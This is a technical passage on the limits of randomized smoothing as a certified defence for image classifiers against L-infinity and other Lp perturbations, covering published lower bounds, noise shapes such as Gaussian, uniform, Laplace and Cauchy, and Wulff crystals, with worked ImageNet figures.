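Uniform noise of width w/delta has a total variation distance of exactly delta from its shifted copy, and its variance is w²/(12 × delta²). For small delta, the combined bound therefore scales correctly with w and delta, but its constant is about 17 times smaller than the one in the uniform noise's variance.

### Perpendicular corners of the cube

For an image, the one-dimensional bound applies to the component of the noise along the direction of a perturbation v. Shifting the noise by v shifts this component by the Euclidean length of v. Any event about the component is also an event about the whole noise vector, so the total variation distance for the component is also at most delta. The bound therefore holds with w equal to the length of v.

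Under an L-infinity budget of e, the longest perturbations reach the corners of the cube and have length e√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The noise's component along each of these directions has a mean square of at least e² × d × (1 − delta) / (200 × delta²).

The proof needs many perpendicular directions that all lead to corners, because a single corner is not enough. For example, noise that brightens or darkens the whole image by one random amount can hide a uniform brightening of size e even if the random amount is only a few times e, whatever the dimension. But this noise does not hide a perturbation that brightens half of the values and darkens the other half.

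A doubling construction gives d perpendicular vectors with entries of 1 and −1 whenever d is a power of two. It starts with (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Each step replaces every vector v with two vectors that have twice as many coordinates, v followed by itself and v followed by −v. From (1, 1) this makes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and from (1, −1) it makes (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). All four are perpendicular to one another, and the vectors remain perpendicular each time the step is repeated.

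By Pythagoras, the squared length of the noise is the sum of its squared components along these d directions. Each squared component averages at least e² × d × (1 − delta) / (200 × delta²), so for L-infinity the total averages at least e² × d² × (1 − delta) / (200 × delta²). For other values of p, a perturbation that changes all values equally and has Lp norm e has Euclidean length e × d^(1/2 − 1/p), and the same sum gives e² × d^(2 − 2/p) in place of e² × d².

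The number of values in an image, d, is rarely a power of two. Blum and colleagues therefore use the largest power of two no greater than d (2,048 for CIFAR-10 and 131,072 for ImageNet) and set the remaining entries of the vectors to zero. This power is always more than half of d, so the bound falls by at most a factor of four, and the constant 200 becomes 800.

For L1, the construction does not show that the required noise grows with d, because a perturbation with L1 norm e spread evenly over all d values has a Euclidean length of only e/√d.

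### From the average pixel to 99% of pixels

So far the theorem sets a minimum only for the total noise. In principle, a few extremely noisy pixel values could meet that minimum while the rest of the image stayed almost clean. Blum and colleagues rule this out with what they call a peeling argument.

Remove the coordinate whose noise has the largest mean square. The noise on the other d − 1 coordinates still overlaps with its shifted copies as before, because a perturbation of those coordinates alone is also a permitted perturbation of the whole image. The theorem therefore applies to them with d − 1 in place of d, and at least one of them must have a mean square no smaller than their average. Remove the largest again and repeat. The i-th noisiest coordinate turns out to have a mean square of at least

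e² × (d − i + 1)^(1 − 2/p) × (1 − delta) / (800 × delta²).

Removing the noisiest 99% of the coordinates leaves about d/100. The theorem applies to these too, and for L-infinity its lower bound on the average mean square is proportional to the number of coordinates. Each removed coordinate is at least as noisy as any that remain, so its mean square must be at least a hundredth of the bound for the average over all d coordinates, and its σ at least a tenth of the corresponding bound. The lower bound on σ therefore still grows with √d for nearly every pixel.

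An example with Gaussian noise shows that the exception for the last 1% of values is real. Suppose that each value of an ImageNet image has its own noise level σ, and that we want to certify a radius of 8/255 at a score gap of 0.5. We can lower σ to 2.6 for 1% of the values if we raise it to 25 for all the others.

### Independent noise and the claim of heavy tails

The theorem has a second part for noise that consists of d independent draws from one distribution on the line. For this part, Blum and colleagues repeat the proof with the mean length of the noise instead of its mean square. Since the largest of d numbers is at least as large as their root mean square, they find that the expected size of the largest noise value is at least

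e × d^(1/2 − 1/p) × (1 − delta) / (24 × delta).

For ImageNet at 8/255 and a score gap of 0.5, this is 0.51, about half the range from black to white. If large values were too rare, the largest of d draws would be smaller than this. For L-infinity, there must be some size s such that the noise on a coordinate exceeds s with probability at least (c × e × (1 − delta) / (s × delta))², where c is a fixed constant. For finite p above 2, the exponent is 2p/(p − 2) instead of 2.

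Blum and colleagues' proof does not establish their conclusion that the distribution is heavy-tailed in sufficiently high dimensions, meaning that the probability of large values does not fall off exponentially. Gaussian noise has light tails, yet it certifies the same L-infinity radius in every dimension if σ grows in proportion to √d, as an appendix to their paper confirms. The inequality has to hold at only one s, and Gaussian noise satisfies it easily at s = σ.

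The noise has to get wider as d grows, but the theorem allows it to remain Gaussian. A heavy tail would follow if a single fixed distribution had to work in all dimensions, but no fixed distribution can. The effects of equal shifts add up across independent coordinates until the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions approaches 1, however heavy the tail.

### A constant about thirty times too small

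For an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, e√d is 12.2. With a score gap of 0.5, the theorem gives a minimum σ of 12.2/20, or 0.61, while Gaussian noise needs a σ of 18. The theorem by itself would thus allow a distribution with about a thirtieth of the Gaussian's σ, and smoothed classifiers still work on ImageNet at a noise level of 0.61. By the peeling argument, 99% of the values would need a σ of only 0.06, or about 16 intensity steps.

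Blum and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not try to optimise the constants. The thirtyfold gap could mean that much better noise exists, or only that the proof's bound is loose. Tightening the loose steps in the proof can show which is true.

We can avoid using a power of two by averaging over all 2^d corner directions instead of d perpendicular corners. For any fixed noise vector, the average of its squared component over these directions is exactly its squared length divided by d, because the cross terms cancel. This removes the factor of four in every dimension.

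The larger loss is in the one-dimensional bound. At delta = 0.5, no interval of width w holds more than half of the probability, so any two percentiles of Z that are 50 points apart, such as the 10th and 60th, must differ by at least w. The squares of two numbers at least w apart add up to at least w²/2. Pairing every percentile in the lower half with the one 50 points above it therefore gives E Z² ≥ w²/4, while the paper's formula gives w²/100. Together, the two changes raise the minimum σ from 0.61 to 6.1.

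The table repeats this calculation for other score gaps, all for 8/255 on ImageNet. The sharpened values follow from the paper's interval lemma but do not appear in the paper.

| Score gap | Minimum σ, published theorem | Minimum σ, sharpened | σ that Gaussian noise needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 35 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 6.1 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

At a gap of 0.5, any distribution needs at least about a third of the Gaussian's noise level to certify an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Equivalently, at the same σ, no distribution can certify a radius more than about three times the Gaussian's. The discrepancy in the published constant therefore comes mostly from the proof.

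Part of the remaining factor of three comes from the first step of the proof. A certificate at score gap delta implies that the total variation distance is at most delta, but guaranteeing the certificate requires a distance below half of delta. Gaussian noise with σ = 18 gives a distance of 0.26 at the corner of the cube. A σ of 9 would be enough to meet the proof's weaker condition, a distance of at most 0.5.

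All the minimum values shrink as delta approaches 1, as the Gaussian requirement does.

Blum and colleagues also prove a converse result that Gaussian noise with σ = 4.5 × (e/delta) × d^(1/2 − 1/p) always meets the total variation condition, so the variance bound has the right dependence on e and d and nearly the right dependence on delta. In an experiment, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side, raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and got similar curves of certified accuracy against L-infinity radius at all three sizes. This confirms that the Gaussian certificate scales as σ/√d, which its formula already implies, but it cannot test a claim about all distributions.

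### What the premises leave out

The minimum noise level applies only to black-box certificates, so a particular network smoothed with far less noise may still give the same prediction everywhere within a large L-infinity radius.

The proof also assumes that the noise distribution is the same at every input except for its centre. Without this assumption, the bound fails. For example, a smoothing scheme could replace every image with the same uniformly grey one. No value would change by more than 0.5, so the "noise" would be small in any dimension, yet the vote would be identical for all inputs and the certified radius would be unlimited. Such a scheme is useless because it erases the image. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) covers noise that varies with the input by adding a condition that rules out such schemes.

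Variance is also a problematic measure of noise because rare but enormous values can dominate it. An extreme example is noise that leaves the image untouched in a quarter of the copies and drowns it completely in the rest. Its variance is huge, as the theorem requires, even though a quarter of the copies are clean. The total variation distance between this noise and any shifted version of it is about a quarter, so it certifies an arbitrarily large radius at score gaps above about 0.5. This does not help in practice, because a class would need more than three quarters of the votes to reach such a gap. Even with every vote from the clean copies, it would need at least two thirds of the votes from the drowned ones. The drowned copies look the same for every image, so the same class would win everywhere.

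Some distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, have infinite variance and so satisfy the theorem trivially. The interval lemma still applies to them because it involves no averages. Along any direction toward a corner of the cube, the interval from −e√d/2 to e√d/2 holds at most delta of the probability. On ImageNet at 8/255 with a score gap of 0.5, the noise component along each such direction is therefore at least 6.1 in absolute value in half of all noisy copies.

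At least a quarter of the noisy copies must have a root mean square noise, taken over the whole image, of 3.0 or more, which is three times the range from black to white. To see why, suppose we pick a corner direction at random. If a copy's root mean square noise is below 3.0, then by Chebyshev's inequality its component along that direction reaches 6.1 with a probability of less than a quarter. But over all copies, the component must reach 6.1 at least half of the time, so at least a quarter of the copies must have noise at or above the 3.0 threshold. In general this threshold is e√d/4, and it grows with the dimension just as the variance bound does.

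This result still allows a few very large values to make up most of the noise in a copy. For a single pixel, the interval lemma only guarantees that the noise is at least e/2 in size half of the time, which is 4 intensity steps here and does not depend on d. Independent Cauchy noise gains nothing from having a few very large values, because its typical value must also grow with √d, but ruling out a gain for other noise takes a separate calculation.

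A classifier can still be useful even when most pixels receive large noise. Yang and colleagues make the fair objection that the theorem is only indirect evidence of a limit on smoothing, because it is not about accuracy. Blum and colleagues argue that the noise will eventually dominate the useful information as images get larger, but they do not prove this, and whether it happens depends on how much redundant detail the larger images contain.

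### A similar bound for a different notion of robustness

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, reach the same √d by another route. They judge a distribution by how much noise it needs to provide a given amount of robustness, and they measure the noise by the expected size of its largest value. Their definition of robustness does not refer to votes. It limits a Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are by averaging a power of the ratio of their densities:

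D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × log E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

The distance between two noise distributions P and Q is measured here by their Rényi divergence of order α, divided by α and maximized over all α above 1. Noise counts as robust at radius e if this maximum is at most some tolerance t whenever P and Q are the noise distributions around two inputs no more than e apart. For Gaussian noise, the divergence divided by α equals the squared L2 distance between the inputs divided by 2σ², for every α.

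For L-infinity, Zheng and colleagues prove that the expected largest noise value must be at least of the order of e√d/√t when tolerances and noise sizes are below some constant. Gaussian noise with σ² = d × e²/(2t) meets their definition, and its largest value is of the order of e√(d log d)/√t. This exceeds the minimum by a factor of about √(log d), which is 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for ImageNet, ignoring constant factors. To their surprise, they conclude that Gaussian noise is an appropriate choice for L-infinity.

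Noise whose density falls off exponentially with the L-infinity norm performed worse than Gaussian noise in experiments, although researchers had expected more from it because its contours are cubes, like the set of permitted attacks. Its largest value grows in proportion to d instead of √d. Gaussian noise certified roughly half of the CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.006 (1.5/255), while the cube-shaped noise did so only at 0.00015. On ImageNet, the radii were 0.0011 for Gaussian noise and 0.000007 for cube-shaped noise.

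This bound uses a weaker measure of noise than Blum and colleagues do. A single very noisy pixel can make the largest value large, and no peeling step extends the result to the other pixels.

The definition of robustness is a more serious limitation. Zheng and colleagues prove that noise which is robust in their sense, with a small enough tolerance, keeps the smoothed prediction stable. An impossibility result needs the converse, that noise which keeps predictions stable is robust in their sense, and this is false. Uniform noise is a counterexample. Any shift moves part of the cube of possible values to where the original noise has zero density, so the ratio of densities there is infinite, and so is the divergence. Yet uniform noise certifies an L1 radius that does not depend on the dimension, and a small L-infinity radius.

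Yang and colleagues criticise the work for this reason, writing that its "non-standard notion of certified robustness" has no consequences for the original problem. They were referring to an earlier manuscript with a different title, which they describe as a bound on the L2 norm of the noise. The May 2020 paper by Zheng and colleagues instead bounds the largest value of the noise. The criticism is too strong for that version, because robustness in the non-standard sense does imply a stable prediction. It is still correct as an objection to the lower bound, because a distribution could violate that bound and have a valid certificate. The result therefore restricts only certificates that rely on this divergence, while the theorem of Blum and colleagues covers every certificate based on the vote.

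## Changing the shape of the noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other Lp balls, and the sharpened version of Blum and colleagues' bound does not rule out noise that certifies about three times the Gaussian radius at the same σ. Some distributions do work better than the Gaussian against L1 attacks, but noise shaped like the L-infinity ball, a cube, is far worse than the Gaussian against L-infinity attacks.

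### A cap for independent noise

Kumar and colleagues consider noise whose d coordinates are drawn independently from one symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses the two-threshold version of the brightness classifier.

Let S be the sum of the d noise values, which has mean zero and variance dσ². Let the two thresholds lie t1 and t2 above the sum at x. For the winning class and the runner-up to have the right probabilities, S must exceed t1 with probability 1 − p1 and exceed t2 with probability p2.

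Chebyshev's inequality bounds these thresholds. Because S is symmetric, half of its large deviations are upward, so S exceeds any t > 0 with probability at most dσ²/(2t²). Therefore t1 is at most σ√d / √(2(1 − p1)), and t2 is at most σ√d / √(2p2).

Brightening every value by e raises the sum by d × e. By the symmetry of S, the vote is tied when this rise equals the average of t1 and t2. The perturbation has Lp norm e × d^(1/p), so for every p the certified radius satisfies

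r_p ≤ σ / (2√2 × d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2).

The power of d is the same as in the Gaussian certificate.

### From Chebyshev to Chernoff

As p1 approaches 1, the cap grows much faster than the Gaussian certificate. If p1 rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, 1/√(1 − p1) goes from 10 to 100, but Φ⁻¹(p1) only goes from 2.3 to 3.7. Kumar and colleagues remove this mismatch for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−|z/b|^q). Setting q to 1 gives Laplace noise and setting it to 2 gives Gaussian noise. As q grows, the noise approaches a uniform distribution between −b and b.

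They replace Chebyshev's inequality with Chernoff's, which averages an exponential of the sum instead of its square. For any positive λ,

P(S > t) ≤ e^(−λt) × (E e^(λZ))^d,

where Z is the noise on one coordinate. The average is a d-th power because the coordinates are independent. For every q of at least 1, E e^(λZ) is at most e^(λ²σ²) as long as λσ is no larger than 1. Choosing λ = t/(2dσ²) then bounds the probability by exp(−t²/(4dσ²)), and solving for the two thresholds gives

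r_p ≤ σ / d^(1/2 − 1/p) × (√ln(1/(1 − p1)) + √ln(1/p2)).

The leading constant depends on how tightly one bounds E e^(λZ). The formula requires 1 − p1 and p2 to be above e^(−d), which is no restriction for images. When p1 is close to 1, Φ⁻¹(p1) is roughly √(2 ln(1/(1 − p1))), so the cap and the Gaussian certificate differ only by a constant factor. Kumar and colleagues conclude that, for p ≥ 2, no generalized Gaussian can beat the ordinary one by more than a constant factor.

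### One case on ImageNet

With σ = 0.25, p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.01, Gaussian noise gives a certified L-infinity radius of 0.38/255. The Chebyshev cap is 1.16/255 for independent noise, and the Chernoff cap is 0.71/255 for generalized Gaussian noise. The largest of these values is only slightly more than one intensity step.

Most of the threefold gap comes from Chebyshev's inequality. By the central limit theorem, the sum of 150,528 independent draws from a fixed distribution with finite variance is very nearly normal. The threshold for p1 is then close to σ√d × Φ⁻¹(p1), and the brightness classifier changes its vote at about 0.38/255, which is where the Gaussian certificate ends. Chebyshev's cap is higher because it also covers noise made of very rare, very large values. The brightness classifier would keep its vote until 1.16/255 only if the noise summed to zero in 98% of copies. If those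 copies have no noise added to them, a classifier that recognises the exact image can detect any change, and the certified radius is zero.

The brightness classifier is the worst case for Gaussian noise, but other noise can have even worse cases. At equal variance, Yang and colleagues' formula for Laplace noise gives an L-infinity radius about 71% of the Gaussian's, or 0.27/255 in this example. The sharp peak of the Laplace density makes small shifts easier to detect.

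Standard asymptotic statistics extends this comparison to other independent noise with a smooth enough density. With two classes, the L-infinity radius in high dimensions approaches

Φ⁻¹(p1) / √(I × d),

where I is the Fisher information of the noise on one coordinate, meaning the average squared slope of the logarithm of its density. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, I is at least 1/σ², and only the Gaussian attains this minimum. So if we fix a distribution and let the dimension grow, no independent noise of this kind certifies a larger L-infinity radius than Gaussian noise of the same variance.

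### Uniform noise on a cube and on an L1 ball

The certified L-infinity radius shrinks with the dimension d even when the noise is uniform on a cube, which looks like the natural match for an L-infinity attack. If each coordinate of the noise ranges from −b to b, brightening every input value by e leaves the original and shifted cubes overlapping in a fraction (1 − e/(2b))^d of their volume. At e = 2b/d, this fraction is below 37%, so some base classifier's winning class can lose its majority after the shift, however large p1 is. Kumar and colleagues therefore cap the L-infinity radius at 2b/d and the Lp radius at 2b / d^(1 − 1/p).

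With σ = 0.25, b is 0.43, and the L-infinity cap on ImageNet is 0.0015/255. The exact formula of Lee and colleagues gives 0.0010/255 at p1 = 0.99, about 1/390 of the radius that Gaussian noise certifies. The radius is this small because the cube has sharp edges. At e = 2b/d, an average of one value per image falls outside its original range, and a classifier can detect the shift from one such value. Gaussian noise has no edge, so a classifier has to combine weak evidence from many values.

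For uniform noise on an L1 ball of radius b, Kumar and colleagues prove a cap of 2b/d on the certified radius for every p. Changing a single input value is enough to show this. If one value changes by r, the original and shifted balls overlap in an L1 ball of radius b − r/2, which contains a fraction (1 − r/(2b))^d of the volume of either ball. A change to one value has the same size in every Lp norm, so the cap does not depend on p.

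This second cap does not fall with the dimension if we hold the noise level σ fixed. An L1 ball of fixed radius b has less room per coordinate as d grows, so σ shrinks too. It is about √2 × b/d, which makes the cap about √2 × σ. The certified L-infinity radius still falls with d, even at fixed σ. In high dimensions, this noise behaves much like independent Laplace noise, and for p1 just above one half, the growth rates that Yang and colleagues calculate give it the same 71% of the Gaussian radius.

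### Certificates matched to L3, L4 and L5

In *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, Hayes (2020) uses generalized Gaussian noise whose shape q equals the attacker's p. His certificate relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of two densities. If the winning class changes between x and x + v, the KL divergence between the two sets of vote shares is at least −ln(2√(p1 × p2) + 1 − p1 − p2). Passing noisy images through f cannot increase the divergence, so v is safe if the divergence between the two noise distributions is below this value.

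For q = 4, the divergence caused by v is

‖v‖₄⁴/b⁴ + 2.03 × ‖v‖₂²/b².

The second term depends on Euclidean length, so the certificate again depends on the dimension. To cover an L4 ball, it must allow for a squared L2 norm of up to √d times the squared L4 norm. On ImageNet with b = 0.25 and p1 = 0.99, the certificate gives an L4 radius of 0.011, while Gaussian noise of the same variance gives 0.017. Some of this gap comes from the shape of the noise and some from the KL divergence. Even for Gaussian noise, a KL certificate reaches an L2 radius of only 1.80σ at p1 = 0.99, while the exact formula gives 2.33σ.

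Hayes tests L3, L4 and L5 on 400 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reports "non-negligible" radii. However, in the L4 tests he sets the same limit on the L2 norm as on the L4 norm, so the results cover only perturbations that meet both limits. Since the L4 norm never exceeds the L2 norm, the certified region is just an L2 ball. With b = 0.25 and p1 = 0.99, its radius is 0.20, compared with 0.34 for Gaussian noise of equal variance. In the L3 and L5 tests, he likewise sets the L1 limit equal to the others, so those regions are L1 balls.

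He also shows that his certified radius falls to zero as p grows unless the noise grows too. He calls this the curse of dimensionality, but the argument does not involve the dimension. As q grows, the noise approaches a uniform distribution, for which any shift makes the KL divergence infinite. The same would happen with a single pixel, even though uniform noise then certifies a radius of 0.98b at p1 = 0.99. The KL certificate fails here, but the noise still protects the pixel.

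Certifying a large finite p instead of L-infinity gives little help, because the caps that Kumar and colleagues proved on the certified radius are almost the same at p = 100 as for L-infinity. Hayes rejects the idea for a different reason, which is that on ImageNet p would have to be about 1.35 million before the Lp ball filled 99% of the volume of the L-infinity cube. Volume is too strict a test. An L100 ball of radius r already contains an L-infinity cube of half-width r/1.13, so using p = 100 would lose only about an eighth of the radius.

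### Cauchy noise

Chebyshev's inequality does not apply to Cauchy noise, which has no finite variance. The noise has density proportional to 1/(1 + (z/γ)²), and half of its values exceed γ in absolute value. The average of d independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single one, so averaging more pixels does not reduce the noise in the brightness classifier's average. At p1 = 0.99, the classifier's vote changes only when every pixel value has risen by 31.8γ, regardless of dimension.

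Other classifiers do detect the shift. The calculation in the rest of this part does not come from the papers on smoothing. The overlap of two densities here means the integral of the square root of their product. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus this overlap. The overlap is useful because it multiplies across independent coordinates. The total variation distance is at least 1 minus the overlap, because the smaller of two nonnegative numbers never exceeds the square root of their product.

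Shifting one Cauchy coordinate by a small e gives an overlap of about 1 − e²/(16γ²). For d coordinates it is about exp(−d × e²/(16γ²)). A certificate at score gap delta requires a total variation distance of at most delta, so

e ≤ 4γ × √ln(1/(1 − delta)) / √d.

The radius falls as 1/√d although the variance is infinite.

For comparison with the earlier ImageNet case, setting γ to 0.17 gives the noise the same median absolute value as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25. At p1 = 0.99, the Hellinger cap is 0.88/255. A simple classifier f lowers it further by counting how many values in the noisy image are above the corresponding values in x. Without a perturbation, each value is above with probability one half. Brightening by e raises this probability by about e/(πγ), which moves the count by d × e/(πγ), while the count's standard deviation is √d/2. The vote changes when the count has moved by Φ⁻¹(p1)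 standard deviations, which happens at e = πγ × Φ⁻¹(p1)/(2√d), or 0.40/255.

Hayes derives the smallest Hellinger distance at which the winning class can change, and his bound certifies a radius of 0.22/255 for Cauchy noise here. The Fisher information formula gives an exact radius of about 0.36/255, slightly below the Gaussian's 0.38/255. The brightness classifier fails under heavy-tailed noise, but another classifier can ignore the tails, and the centre of the Cauchy density is as narrow as the Gaussian's.

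### The best contours

Noise with independent coordinates is only a small part of the possible choices. Yang and colleagues allow the coordinates to depend on one another and look for the best shape for the noise's contours, the surfaces on which its density is constant. Gaussian noise has spherical contours, and the contours of Laplace noise are the surfaces of L1 balls.

The analysis begins with noise that is uniform on a body of volume 1. A small shift moves part of the body outside its original position, and with the worst-case classifier, the top class loses a share of the votes equal to the volume of that part. The leak rate is this volume divided by the size of the shift, and for small shifts it depends only on the direction. When p1 is just above 1/2, the certified radius is p1 − 1/2 divided by the highest leak rate over the permitted directions. The best body is therefore the one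 that makes this highest rate as low as possible.

The best shape for the noise is a Wulff crystal, named after George Wulff, who proposed a similar rule for the shapes of real crystals in 1901. This shape generally differs from that of the set of permitted attacks. It is a ball for L2 attacks but a cube for L1 attacks. The prediction worked well in experiments. On ImageNet at an L1 radius of 2.0, Yang and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 42% with uniform noise on a cube, compared with 26% for Laplace noise, the previous best choice.

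For L-infinity attacks, the Wulff crystal is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve identical faces, in three. For inputs the size of an image, it is a polytope too complicated to sample from. In any dimension, it fits between two spheres whose radii differ by a factor of √2. Yang and colleagues find, using a partly heuristic calculation, that in high dimensions a ball has nearly the same leak rate as the crystal, while a cube and an L1 ball do not.

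The cube does badly because it has a large surface area. For d = 150,528, the dimension of a photograph-sized input, a cube of volume 1 has a surface area of about 301,000, while a ball of the same volume has about 1,600. A corner perturbation shifts the cube along every axis at once, and each of these shifts reduces its overlap with the original cube.

Yang and colleagues also prove a version for non-uniform noise. Among symmetric densities whose contours enclose the same volumes, those with Wulff crystal contours have the lowest leak rate at p1 = 1/2. The comparison fixes these volumes, not the variance, and the theorem applies only to inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right.

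### How far Gaussian noise is from the best

A short calculation, also not in the papers, replaces the heuristic step and compares distributions at equal variance. Consider any symmetric noise with density h and average variance σ² per coordinate. Its leak rate toward a corner v, whose entries are all 1 or −1, is half the integral of |∇h · v|, where ∇h is the gradient of h.

The leak rate at the worst corner is at least the average over all corners. By Khintchine's inequality, for any vector g, the average of |g · v| over all corners v is at least the length of g divided by √2. The worst leak rate is therefore at least 1/(2√2) times the integral of the gradient's length. By the divergence theorem, this integral is at least d − 1 times the average of 1/‖η‖₂, where ‖η‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the noise. That average is at least 1/(σ√d).

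For large d, every distribution therefore has a leak rate of at least 0.354 × √d/σ, compared with 0.399 × √d/σ for Gaussian noise. When p1 is just above one half, no symmetric noise with a density can certify an L-infinity radius more than 13% larger than the Gaussian's at the same σ. The sharpened variance bound allowed a radius nearly three times the Gaussian's at a score gap of 0.1.

When the vote is more decisive, the certified radius depends on the tails of the noise distribution as well as its contours. The table applies the formulas of Yang and colleagues to ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and p1 = 0.99.

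| Noise | Contours | L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Spheres | 0.38/255 |
| Exponential in the L2 norm | Spheres | 0.38/255 |
| Uniform in a ball | Sphere | 0.22/255 |
| Laplace | L1 balls | 0.27/255 |
| Exponential in the L-infinity norm | Cubes | 0.0029/255 |
| Uniform in a cube | Cube | 0.0010/255 |

Uniform noise in a ball has the same leak rate as Gaussian noise at p1 = 1/2, but gives a smaller radius at p1 = 0.99 because it has no tail. Yang and colleagues find that a heavier tail increases the radius when p1 is close to 1, provided that most of the noise still lies close to a single contour. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had proposed adding a spike of density at the centre, because Gaussian noise in high dimensions leaves that region almost empty, but the spike only reduces the radius.

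Yang and colleagues also compared the shapes experimentally on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network for each distribution at noise levels from 0.15 upward, certified with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and kept the best certified accuracy at each radius. For L-infinity, noise with spherical contours did better than noise with cubic or L1-ball contours. In their L2 tests, the other spherical distributions matched the Gaussian but did not beat it.

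### Whether the shape changes the vote itself

All the calculations so far hold p1 fixed. If a network could classify inputs more easily under some other noise, p1 could be higher at the same variance, which could make up for a weaker certificate. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that p1 depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

Yang and colleagues found that, at equal σ, uniform cube noise gave higher accuracy than Gaussian or Laplace noise on a convolutional network. The advantage was greater for a modern residual network than for the older AlexNet. A fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels, showed no difference. The advantage disappeared when they rotated the noise in the space of all pixel values, so that its cube no longer lined up with individual pixels. They attribute the advantage to an interaction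 between convolutional networks, images and this particular noise. Certifying with a different distribution from the one used in training lowered accuracy for every pair they tested at σ = 0.5.

So the shape of the noise can affect the vote, at least for uniform noise, but the effect would have to be very large to matter for L-infinity. At a p1 of 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 0.38/255. Laplace noise would need a p1 of 0.9995 to match that. Uniform cube noise at σ = 0.25 cannot match it even if every vote agrees, because its radius on ImageNet never exceeds 0.0010/255. It would need a σ of at least 94, where the range from black to white is 1.

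## Keeping different inputs distinguishable

Noise that is wide enough certifies any radius. Gaussian noise with σ = 18 certifies an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet at a score gap of 0.5, and σ = 1,800 would certify a radius a hundred times as large, which is more than the range from black to white. Such noise destroys almost all of the image, so the smoothed classifier g returns the same class for nearly every photograph. A limit on the radius therefore needs a second requirement that rules out useless schemes. Yang and colleagues require that noisy copies of clearly different inputs remain distinguishable, a condition that does not involve variance or accuracy.

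### The definition of useful smoothing

A smoothing scheme assigns to every input x a distribution q_x, from which the noisy copies of x come. Yang and colleagues call a scheme useful, with radius e, margin s and advantage ℓ, if it meets two conditions:

1. If x and y are less than e apart, every set with probability at least 1/2 + s under q_x has probability at least 1/2 under q_y.
2. If x and y are at least 1 apart, there is some set whose probabilities under q_x and q_y differ by at least ℓ.

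Each set represents the inputs to which a two-class base classifier f assigns one of its labels. The first condition is then a black-box certificate of radius e for a top-class probability p1 of 1/2 + s, or a score gap of 2s. Under the second condition, some base classifier, possibly one built for this pair alone, gives x and y different shares of the vote. If x and y are equally likely beforehand, someone who sees one noisy copy can correctly guess which of them it came from with probability at least (1 + ℓ)/2. An advantage of 0.9 means 95% correct guesses.

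Either condition is easy to meet alone. Replacing every input with the same grey image certifies an unlimited radius, but the advantage is zero. Adding no noise gives an advantage of 1 but certifies nothing, because some base classifier separates x from any other input, however close.

### Inputs as points in a space of distributions

Yang and colleagues treat a smoothing scheme as a map from each input x to a distribution q_x, and measure the distance between distributions by total variation. The second condition requires inputs at least 1 apart to map to distributions at least ℓ apart.

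The first condition implies that inputs less than e apart end up at most 2s apart. Blum and colleagues use this bound, which says that the total variation distance is no greater than the score gap. Yang and colleagues prove it for any two distributions, even when one is not a shifted copy of the other.

With a single input value, these two facts limit the radius. Going from 0 to 1 takes about 1/e steps of size e. Each step moves the distribution by at most 2s, and together they must move it by at least ℓ, so e is at most about 2s/ℓ. This argument works in any dimension, but the bound doesn't depend on d. To get one that does, we have to compare changes to single values with changes to all values at once.

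### Cotype

In Euclidean space, taking a step of length 1 along each of d perpendicular axes leads to a point √d from the start, whichever direction each step takes. In the L-infinity norm, that point, a corner of the cube, is only 1 from the start. Cotype, a concept from the theory of normed spaces, measures this kind of shortfall.

The cotype 2 constant of a norm is the smallest number C such that, for every finite list of vectors x₁, ..., xₙ,

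average of ‖±x₁ ± x₂ ± ... ± xₙ‖ ≥ (1/C) × √(‖x₁‖² + ... + ‖xₙ‖²),

where the average is over all choices of signs. For the d unit coordinate vectors, every choice of signs gives a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1, with Lp norm d^(1/p). The square root on the right is √d. So C must be at least d^(1/2 − 1/p), the factor that also separates an L2 radius from an Lp radius. For L-infinity it is √d, or 388 on ImageNet, and a theorem of Fritz John from 1948 implies that no norm on d numbers has a constant of a larger order. For p of at most 2, the constant stays bounded in every dimension.

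Total variation distance also has a small constant, because it is half the L1 distance between two densities and Khintchine's inequality gives C ≤ √2 for L1. A map from L-infinity into total variation must therefore distort distances.

The conflict is easiest to see if we pretend that densities change linearly as the input moves. Changing one value by 1 then moves the distribution by at least ℓ, so changing it by e moves it by at least e × ℓ. By the cotype inequality, changing all d values by e, with random signs, moves the distribution by at least e × ℓ × √d/√2 on average. But these changes stay within the certified radius, where the distribution can move by at most 2s. Hence

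e ≤ 2√2 × s / (ℓ√d).

For large changes to a single input value to be detectable, small changes must also alter the distribution of noisy inputs at least slightly, and the effects of small changes to many values add up.

### The theorem

Real smoothing schemes are not linear, and the general result of Yang and colleagues is weaker in its dependence on s and ℓ. Their Theorem 7.3 says that there are universal constants c and K such that, for any norm with cotype 2 constant C, every useful scheme with s/ℓ below c satisfies

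e ≤ K × (s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C.

Corollary 7.4 uses the constants for Lp norms to show that, for every p ≥ 1, the radius e is at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2). For L-infinity, the bound is a constant divided by √d. For p up to 2, the smaller value is 1, and this bound doesn't require cotype. If e were greater than 1, the images of two inputs at distance 1 would have to be both within 2s of each other and at least ℓ apart.

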